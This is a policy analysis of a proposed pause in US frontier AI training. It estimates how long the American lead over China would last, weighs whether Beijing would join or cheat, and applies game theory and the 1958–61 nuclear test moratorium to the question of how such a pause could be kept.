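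Before the pause, China stayed a roughly constant distance behind the US, so it was advancing at about the American pace. If it continues at that pace (k = 1), a 7-month lead (L = 7) is gone after 7 months. If it keeps only half that pace (k = 0.5), the lead lasts 14 months. The table shows how many months the lead lasts, including for leads of 4 months (the smallest gap Epoch has found) and 9 months (Epoch's average plus ChinaTalk's two months).

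| Lead at the start | k = 1 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | about 5 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 | about 9 | 14 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 18 |

The value of k is an assumption, since nobody can measure it until the United States stops, but some published estimates imply a value. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which implies a k of about 0.3 to 0.7. IFP's numbers imply about 0.5, if China would need 13 months to close a 6.5-month gap once it could no longer distil.

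These values may be too low for the first months of a pause. Chinese companies are about seven months behind, so they would start the pause with seven months of released American models still to learn from. They would probably keep nearly the same pace at first, then slow down as they approached the best model they could copy. The lead would therefore shrink fastest at the start, which a constant k does not reflect.

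American companies could change this by restricting access to their models, and they have started to. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that hiding the reasoning helps less with coding, because the code and the model's actions stay visible and a Chinese developer can check copied code by running tests. Coding is also the skill that matters most for building better AI. During a pause, the companies would depend on selling their existing models, so they would be reluctant to restrict access much further.

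### What could make China faster

ChinaTalk may overestimate how much China depends on American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and easier than hiring human experts, but China has plenty of experts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also found that the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February probably had very mixed effects.

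If they are right, China would have to spend money and take some months to adjust to the end of drafting, and k would then climb back towards 1. But the argument has a weakness, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute. China is short of compute, and doing without American outputs would make that shortage worse.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media reported that he thinks distillation can help a company close the gap with the leaders but makes it hard to overtake them. If American companies paused, ByteDance would presumably keep close to its current pace while its domestic rivals slowed, so an estimate of k based on the average Chinese company might be too low for the one that matters most.

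Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Knowing that a result is possible is a large part of what helps others reproduce it. Chinese companies would keep that knowledge during a pause, but only about what American companies had already done.

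If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, L would fall to almost nothing at once, whatever the value of k, though China would still need chips to run the model and improve on it. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state. It concludes that a company that stops and spends the time on security might have a longer lead when it matters most than one that races ahead, which may only be building a better model for China to steal. This is a good argument for a pause of a few months, but only if the company does improve its security, and the pause would do nothing to protect models that already exist.

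More chips would raise k, but for now China depends on foreign ones. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of next year. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but their largest source is renting chips in data centres abroad. Washington has tightened its rules on renting, and on 16 November it said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

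In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (July 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Memory is still a problem. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. New Chinese factories are therefore unlikely to change the result of a pause of less than a year, but they could matter a great deal in a pause of several years.

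Beijing could also make better use of the chips China already has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If the Chinese government gave most of China's chips to one project, that project might advance faster than any Chinese company does today, and k could exceed 1. An American pause would give Beijing a good reason to try this.

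So k = 0.5 is plausible but optimistic. A cautious American official would plan for a k between 0.5 and 1, so a complete stop would use up a seven-month lead in 7 to 14 months. That is longer than Sacks's remark that every month counts would suggest, but much shorter than the slowdown some researchers think necessary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that making the risks very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China.

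### The cost depends on what stops

The formula applies to a complete stop, and none of the pauses so far has been complete. For a narrower pause, P should be the amount of American progress lost, which can be much less than the length of the pause.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the clearest case. The AI Futures Project uses its model to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true figure were a week and China didn't slow down, the delay would use up only about 3% of a seven-month lead. The national lead would probably shrink by less, because OpenAI and Google haven't made matching delays.

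The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is paused. Pretraining may also use a smaller share of a company's computing than it used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Qian cites, estimates that pretraining's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training rises from 5% to 55%. This seems to conflict with UA.News's description of pretraining as the most expensive stage. If SemiAnalysis is right, a treaty that banned only pretraining would not cover most of the training.

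A waiting period before new models may do AI research would have a larger effect. Lifland's team estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The team generously assumed that this wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions.

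A pause causes delay by interrupting recursive self-improvement, and the delay adds up over several generations of models. It is small if AI contributes little to research and largest if AI is close to doing the research alone, which is also when supporters of a pause think slowing down is most valuable.

But the AI Futures Project expects that under such a rule, companies would often release a model to the public before using it for their own research. Chinese companies could then start copying it immediately, and might even use it in their own AI research while its American developer was still waiting. A waiting period that binds only American companies would slow them without slowing China much, so k would stay close to 1. Two months of American delay would then shorten the lead by about two months.

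Unlike a pause, holding back releases while training continues would protect the American lead. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months. If drafting behind American releases is worth about six months to China, Chinese companies would lose roughly that advantage, and the real gap would stay about the same or even widen. The best public American models would look worse compared with Chinese ones, though the best private ones would not. Outsiders would also know less about what the unreleased models could do.

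A limit on compute falls in between. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in training compute is worth a 13-month lead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each halving of American training compute would eventually shorten the lead by a little over three months. The United States could therefore halve its training compute and still be ahead, but cutting it to a sixteenth would eliminate the lead.

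### Is any lead large enough?

These estimates would be most useful to a government that had decided how much of its lead it could spare. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that the American government will ever decide this. When she visited Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from their policies that they consider a larger lead always better.

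Qian believes the problem is mainly psychological. For years benchmarks have shown China months behind, but people who fear losing find other evidence that it is about to win. Some point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power can't make up for missing chips. Others point to Chinese researchers returning home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Answering one of these worries doesn't remove the anxiety behind it, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to slow down. Sacks's remark fits her account, since someone who thinks every month counts will object to a pause however large the lead is.

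The best reply, which the AI Futures Project had already made, is that the United States can speed up again. A government can set a minimum lead in advance, watch Chinese progress and resume if the gap shrinks to that minimum, so it doesn't have to feel safe about the whole length of a pause before starting one. The minimum has to allow for the time a restart takes. If new American models would arrive three months after work resumed, the United States would have to restart three months before the date in the table, which is 4 months into the pause if k = 1 or 11 months if k = 0.5.

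The plan requires the government to notice China catching up. It would probably have some warning, because Chinese companies tend to release models quickly and let anyone download them. If they began to keep their best models secret, the American government would have to set a higher minimum. Qian's objection also applies to whoever sets the minimum, since an anxious official could choose one so high that the pause never starts. If Congress could agree on a number, it could make that harder by writing the number and a specific index into the law.

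## Would China join a pause, and would it keep to one?

If China stopped training too, the American government would have much less reason to limit how much of its lead it gives up during a pause. Chinese officials have not publicly accepted or rejected a pause. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, Beijing responded mostly to what Amodei had said about China.

### What Beijing has said

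The closest thing to an official answer came from the Foreign Ministry on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. A Reuters reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). He was clearly annoyed with Amodei, but he did not say whether China would slow down.

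The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article the day before in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's most senior and detailed statement so far on the security risks of AI. Chen lists six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces. The first is that "hostile forces" could use AI to mass-produce rumours and threaten China's political system. The others are cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and the use of AI in war.

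Chen's article is better evidence of his priorities than of his opinion of a pause. He probably wrote it before Amodei's essay appeared, and his list of risks doesn't mention a slowdown. The Washington Post treated the article as part of Beijing's reaction to the pacing proposals, according to a summary by The Insider, a Russian news outlet, but the passage quoted as evidence is a complaint about export controls, which Beijing has been making for years. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks Chen was drawing a red line before the September summit, according to World Journal, which cites the New York Times. In his reading, Beijing will not trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement. A halt to training wouldn't obviously require Beijing to give up either, though allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres might.

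State media were harsher. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial isn't government policy, but this one had a point. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing, but in the same essay he also wanted to keep China behind. He asked Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

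Two weeks earlier, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). If the account reflects official thinking, the federal law that Amodei has since asked for would partly meet that condition.

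Chinese scholars had considered a pause before September, because Anthropic had raised the idea in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives several reasons for scepticism. Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and no independent body exists to check them. Models would go through several generations while governments negotiated. Thousands of startups, universities and open-source projects would be outside any agreement. The paper also notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days before it proposed the pause, and released two new models five days after the proposal.

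Very few organisations can afford a frontier training run, so the objection about startups and universities is weak. The objection about verification is much stronger, and American sceptics share it. The Fudan analysis cites Sacks, and its argument about motives resembles what he says about Anthropic.

Other Chinese experts take catastrophic risk more seriously, and some have access to the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network set up in February 2025 to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. The network's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for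 international coordination, even as it invested heavily in AI.

### Why China might join

A halt to training would restrain the United States more than China, because American companies are ahead and have far more chips to leave idle.

A halt would also stop American models from getting better at hacking Chinese systems. Chen writes that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which attackers can find software flaws on an industrial scale, and that this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) adds that an American security company used AI this year to develop an experimental tool for breaking into accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. A pause wouldn't remove these tools, but it would give Chinese engineers time to repair software before the next ones arrived.

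Xi Jinping raised the danger of losing control of AI in a speech in July, according to Chan. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes Xi asking in that speech how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face, and a senior official at the internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. These remarks show concern, but none of them is a call to stop training, and Chan describes them as limited signs.

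### Why China might refuse

From Beijing's point of view, the United States would be proposing a pause while it was ahead, and the pause could keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chinese AI companies are trying to move faster to close the gap, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

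The offer would look worse to China if American export controls stayed in place, as Amodei wants. China would then give up frontier training without gaining access to the chips it would need to compete once training resumed. On 9 September its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Beijing would presumably want the controls eased in exchange for a pause, but American supporters of pacing are among the people least willing to ease them.

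China also has its own plans for governing AI, and a pause does not obviously fit them. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China championed, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* describes China's approach as balancing innovation, security and development rather than only controlling risk. Chinese officials also want to help poorer countries develop AI, and it would be awkward for them to promise this while agreeing with Washington to stop improving the technology.

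China's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through industry, government and daily life, and Chen writes that AI products already had more than 500 million users in China by June. Most of that work could continue with existing models if a pause allowed inference, so domestic policy is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But Chen also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and a strategic industry, in Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. For an official who sees AI that way, wide use at home would not make up for staying behind.

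The most important disagreement may be about timing. According to Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less compute, are progressing more slowly, and believe that a takeoff (AI improving itself faster and faster) is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to share that view. Chan is interpreting them from outside, but their emphasis on supply chains and adoption fits his account.

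If takeoff is far off, China has time to build more chips and catch up, and a freeze would mainly deprive it of that chance. If takeoff is close, the country with the most compute will probably pull away fastest, and a seven-month gap could become permanent. China would then have a strong reason to want everyone to stop. If Beijing believed Amodei's warnings, they would give it a better reason to join a pause than anything he has said about China. But warnings from the head of an American company that wants China denied chips are unlikely to convince Beijing.

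### What China could gain without cheating

If both countries agreed to stop only frontier training runs, China could still improve its position in several ways, and the United States could match some of them.

**Chips.** Chen's article calls for more research on chips and software frameworks, and for faster construction of data pools and a national computing network, according to Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*. None of this involves a frontier training run. The United States could build more chips too, and starts from a far larger base. The ratio between the two countries' compute is what would matter after a restart. If China tripled its compute during a long pause while the United States grew its own by half, the American advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, that would eventually shorten the American lead by a little over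 three months. These growth rates are illustrative, and China would struggle to triple its compute quickly while it is short of memory and foreign equipment.

**Algorithms.** Researchers in both countries could use small experiments to look for ways to get more from each chip. American companies would probably find more, because they have more compute for experiments and better models to help with the research. Some of their findings would reach China anyway, as new methods usually do. The Fudan analysis notes that outsiders struggle to detect algorithmic progress, so a ban on it would be nearly impossible to enforce.

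**Distillation** is the gain that the United States could not match, since American companies have no better Chinese models to copy. If American models stayed on sale, Chinese companies could keep training on their outputs in runs too small for the agreement to cover. They probably couldn't catch up that way, but they could narrow the gap. Beijing would probably resist a clause against distillation. China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET's summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

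China would gain mainly from distillation in a pause of a few months, but chips would matter more over several years. American negotiators might try to cover both in the agreement, but each addition would make it less attractive to China and harder to check.

### Would China cheat?

China could also gain by training a frontier model in secret. The temptation to do this, too, depends partly on when Beijing expects takeoff. If it thinks takeoff is distant, a secret run would bring it little more than some months of progress. If the United States found out, it would resume training with its full advantage in compute, and China would have lost an agreement that mainly restrained its rival. On those assumptions, cheating isn't worth the risk for China unless it can hide the run for a long time.

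If Beijing came to believe that takeoff was close, a secret training run could become worth a large risk of discovery, because it might lead to a decisive advantage. That belief would therefore give China both its best reason to join a pause and its best reason to cheat on one, and the same goes for the United States.

Beijing would also have to make Chinese companies comply. Its regulators already deal with AI developers, who must register most new models for the public and pass a series of tests before release. But a company could train a model for months before it had to register anything. The network that Singer and colleagues describe did not seem, in mid-2025, to be set up to test frontier models independently. Like the United States, China would need new rules on training, and people to enforce them.

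Chinese experts also doubt that Americans would comply. The Fudan analysis cites the agreements that the US Department of Defense made in May with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. It treats the agreements as a sign that leading AI research is moving where outsiders can't see it, although using a model on a classified network isn't the same as training one there. A Chinese official who suspected a secret American programme could justify a Chinese one as insurance.

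### What the two governments have discussed

Official talks have covered much less than a pause. Before the September summit, Treasury secretary Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Neither government has to blame the other for these dangers, which probably made them easier to raise.

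After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced the dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the separate channel for incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese statement said it would be in November.

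When the US and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, they had only agreed to create it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Arab48 adds that the White House hadn't named the agencies that would run it.

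Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Such notifications could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but they would not show whether anyone was training a frontier model.

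Experts expected the November round to take place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen and to achieve little. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. By early December, there seemed to be no public report on whether the November round had taken place or what it had produced.

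Nothing public suggests that a training pause was on the agenda. Neither government's statement on the dialogue mentions one, and the topics Bessent described before the summit didn't include one. He had rejected a pause on 8 September, and six days later Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". The two sides may have discussed a pause privately, and talks about "risks" could come to include one. But there is no sign that the United States has asked China to pause, so Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" remains untested.

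## Why might a pause fail even if both governments prefer it?

Even if Bessent is wrong about China and both governments would rather pause than race, the pause could fail because each government would have to decide whether to keep it without being sure what the other was doing. Game theory has two simple models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side wants to cheat only if it thinks the other will.

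### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The table below shows a pause as a prisoner's dilemma, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds | China resumes |
|---|---|---|
| US holds | 2, 2 | −6, 10 |
| US resumes | 10, −6 | −2, −2 |

If China holds, the United States gets 2 by holding and 10 by resuming. If China resumes, the United States gets −6 by holding and −2 by resuming. Resuming is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both resume and get −2 instead of the 2 they would get if both held. Trust doesn't help, because the United States would gain 8 by resuming if it were certain China was holding, but only 4 if it were certain China was resuming.

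The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The next table differs only in that resuming alone is worth 1 instead of 10.

| | China holds | China resumes |
|---|---|---|
| US holds | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| US resumes | 1, −6 | −2, −2 |

Neither government now wants to leave a pause that the other is keeping. But holding while the other resumes is still the worst outcome for the government that holds, so a government that doubts its rival might resume to protect itself. If q is the probability that China holds, holding is worth 8q − 6 to the United States on average, and resuming is worth 3q − 2. Holding is better only if q is above 80%. A government that saw a 70% chance of its rival holding would therefore resume, even though it would prefer that both hold.

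Researchers disagree about which model from game theory fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so by this measure a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the harm a country might do to itself with AI, and most of the disagreement is about that harm.

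*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases risks, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that the race is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt.

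Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is to the country that builds it. Suppose a secret project is worth 10 if it succeeds, but has a probability *a* of causing a disaster worth −20. Its average value is then 10 − 30*a*, which is less than 2 if *a* is above about 27%. A government that thought the risk was higher than that would be in a stag hunt, and wouldn't cheat on a rival it trusted even if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. A government that put the risk at 5% would value the project at 8.5 and be in a prisoner's dilemma.

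*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that rivals will race however large the potential catastrophe. Each moves early to avoid coming second, and holding back offers no protection because the catastrophe would hit all of them whoever caused it. This reasoning makes sense if a government expects its rival to build dangerous AI anyway, but less sense if the rival is keeping to a pause, because a government that cheated would then be creating the danger itself.

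A pause could fail even if both governments prefer it, because neither Washington nor Beijing knows how dangerous the other thinks AI is. Talking might not settle that, since a government that planned to cheat would have every reason to sound worried. If a pause were a stag hunt, in which both governments knew that each would rather pause as long as the other did, they should be able to agree on one by talking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) finds it far-fetched that two states would fail at this if coordination were their only problem.

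### The commitment problem

Fearon asked why rational states fight wars. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem. States may fail to reach or keep such a settlement because at least one would have an incentive to break it and nobody can force it to comply.

He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repetition solves many prisoner's dilemmas, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. It doesn't help the gunslingers, because a dead victim can't retaliate. An AI pause would have the same problem if successful cheating led to permanent dominance. If cheating gained only a few months, the victim could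 still retaliate, and repetition would help.

Fearon also works out how large the advantage of going first has to be before no peaceful bargain can survive. Let p_f be the chance that state A wins if it attacks first, and p_s its chance of winning if B attacks first. Let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side, as fractions of what is at stake. No bargain can enforce itself if:

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

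The same reasoning applies to a pause, with resuming in place of attacking. Suppose the United States would have a 60% chance of winning the race if it restarted first, and a 40% chance if China did. A pause could survive only if the two countries' combined losses from racing, including the danger from AI itself, exceeded 20% of the value of winning. Fearon doubts that the extreme case, where no bargain would hold, has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought striking first was a great advantage, they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

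Fearon thinks shifts in power have mattered more in practice. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes.

A commitment problem could end a pause even if both sides fully complied. If new Chinese chips were eroding the American advantage in compute, American officials might want to resume training before that advantage was gone. Inspectors couldn't prevent this, because there would be no violation to detect.

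### What models of AI races leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, shows why developers might want a pause but not how they could keep one. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds another team succeeding. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

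For two teams with maximum enmity, whose skills can vary as much as their safety levels, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows any team's skill, including its own. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. If two teams with maximum enmity know each other's skill, the chance is 67%, because a team with a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners.

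Each team in the model chooses its level of safety alone. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be more careful, but they don't model how the teams would enforce an agreement. Their result about information raises a concern about inspections, which might show each government how close its rival is as well as whether it is complying. This is a reason to design inspections that reveal as little as possible about the AI systems themselves. It isn't a reason to do without inspections, since the model doesn't include a pause to inspect.

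*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a pause agreement between two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country pauses, pays for monitoring, and decides whether to restart if it catches the other cheating.

### How likely must detection be?

The chance of detection needed to keep a government from cheating depends on three values. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2 to each, and resuming without detection is worth 10. If the rival detects the resumption, it races too, and the outcome is worth −2. Let d be the chance of detection. Resuming is then worth, on average:

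10(1 − d) − 2d = 10 − 12d

Resuming is better than holding if 10 − 12d is greater than 2, so the pause lasts only if the chance of detection, d, exceeds about 67%. If H is the value of holding, U of undetected resumption and R of a race, the general threshold is (U − H) / (U − R). The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Case | Both hold | Undetected resumption | Race | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
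| Starting case | 2 | 10 | −2 | 67% |
| Larger prize | 2 | 20 | −2 | 82% |
| More feared race | 2 | 10 | −10 | 40% |
| Larger prize, more feared race | 2 | 20 | −10 | 60% |
| More valuable pause | 5 | 10 | −2 | 42% |

An official who believes that the winner takes everything might value the prize at 100, which would make the threshold 96%. No inspection system is likely to be that good. Persuading governments that a lead in AI would be less decisive than they think might therefore help a pause as much as better inspections.

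Gan's example has a much smaller prize for cheating. A pause is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and a race 1, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time, and a government that considered one successful cheat a disaster would want a much higher chance of detection.

The table also assumes that the victim would restart after detecting a violation. In the starting case it would, because racing is worth −2 and staying paused while the other side advances is worth −6. But if a race is worth −10, the victim would rather stay paused, and the cheater knows this. The 40% threshold then no longer applies, because even certain detection would not deter a cheater who expects no response. Fear of a race therefore helps sustain a pause only if each side fears falling behind even more.

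Gan finds the same problem in his own model when he sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, as his scenario implies. The leader's threat to restart isn't credible for about the first six months. After that, safety research done during the pause has reduced the danger of a race enough that the leader would carry out its threat.

Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can stabilise an agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. If the checks worked almost in real time, a defector would have very little time, perhaps only hours, to turn its head start into a decisive advantage.

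### How time changes the payoffs

Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so both countries would have 16 times as much after two years. With the same software, a training run that had taken three months would then take less than a week. If better algorithms also made each chip four times as productive by then (an invented figure), the run would take less than a day and a half.

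This gives each side less time to catch the other cheating. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of cheating to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap between the two countries' best models hasn't changed. Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth to either country. In Gan's main example, this happens in month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the pause can't begin.

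The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it only requires computing capacity to keep growing while limits on training stay the same.

Gan also finds that a pause is harder to keep between more equal countries. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Easing American chip controls in exchange for a pause would therefore leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

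When the pause ended, developers would have years of accumulated chips and ideas to use at once. They could train models far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied, and each country would want to do so before the other. An agreement could reduce this jump in capability by limiting the growth of compute or by raising the training limit in steps. Safety research during the pause would also help. In Gan's scenario, which assumes that such research works well, a 12-month mutual pause spent on it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%.

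A pause could also fail because governments change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a two-year pause that began after January 2027 would outlast it. His successor might value the pause less or fear China more, and China can't know this in advance. A long pause would therefore depend on leaders who never agreed to it, as the nuclear test moratorium did when Kennedy succeeded Eisenhower.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

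The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, without inspections or a treaty. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He was willing to extend the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

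The moratorium nearly failed in its first week. The talks opened on 31 October and the Americans and British stopped testing, but the Soviet Union carried on. On 7 November, Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet Union then stopped too. The United States had detected a violation and chosen not to retaliate, which preserved the moratorium. The worked example doesn't allow for that choice, since it assumes that detection always leads to a race.

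The original year ended without an agreement. Time reported in 1959 that Eisenhower had overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to extend the suspension by two months. He let it expire at the end of December. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any tests in advance and continue weapons research in its laboratories. After that, the moratorium continued only through mutual restraint.

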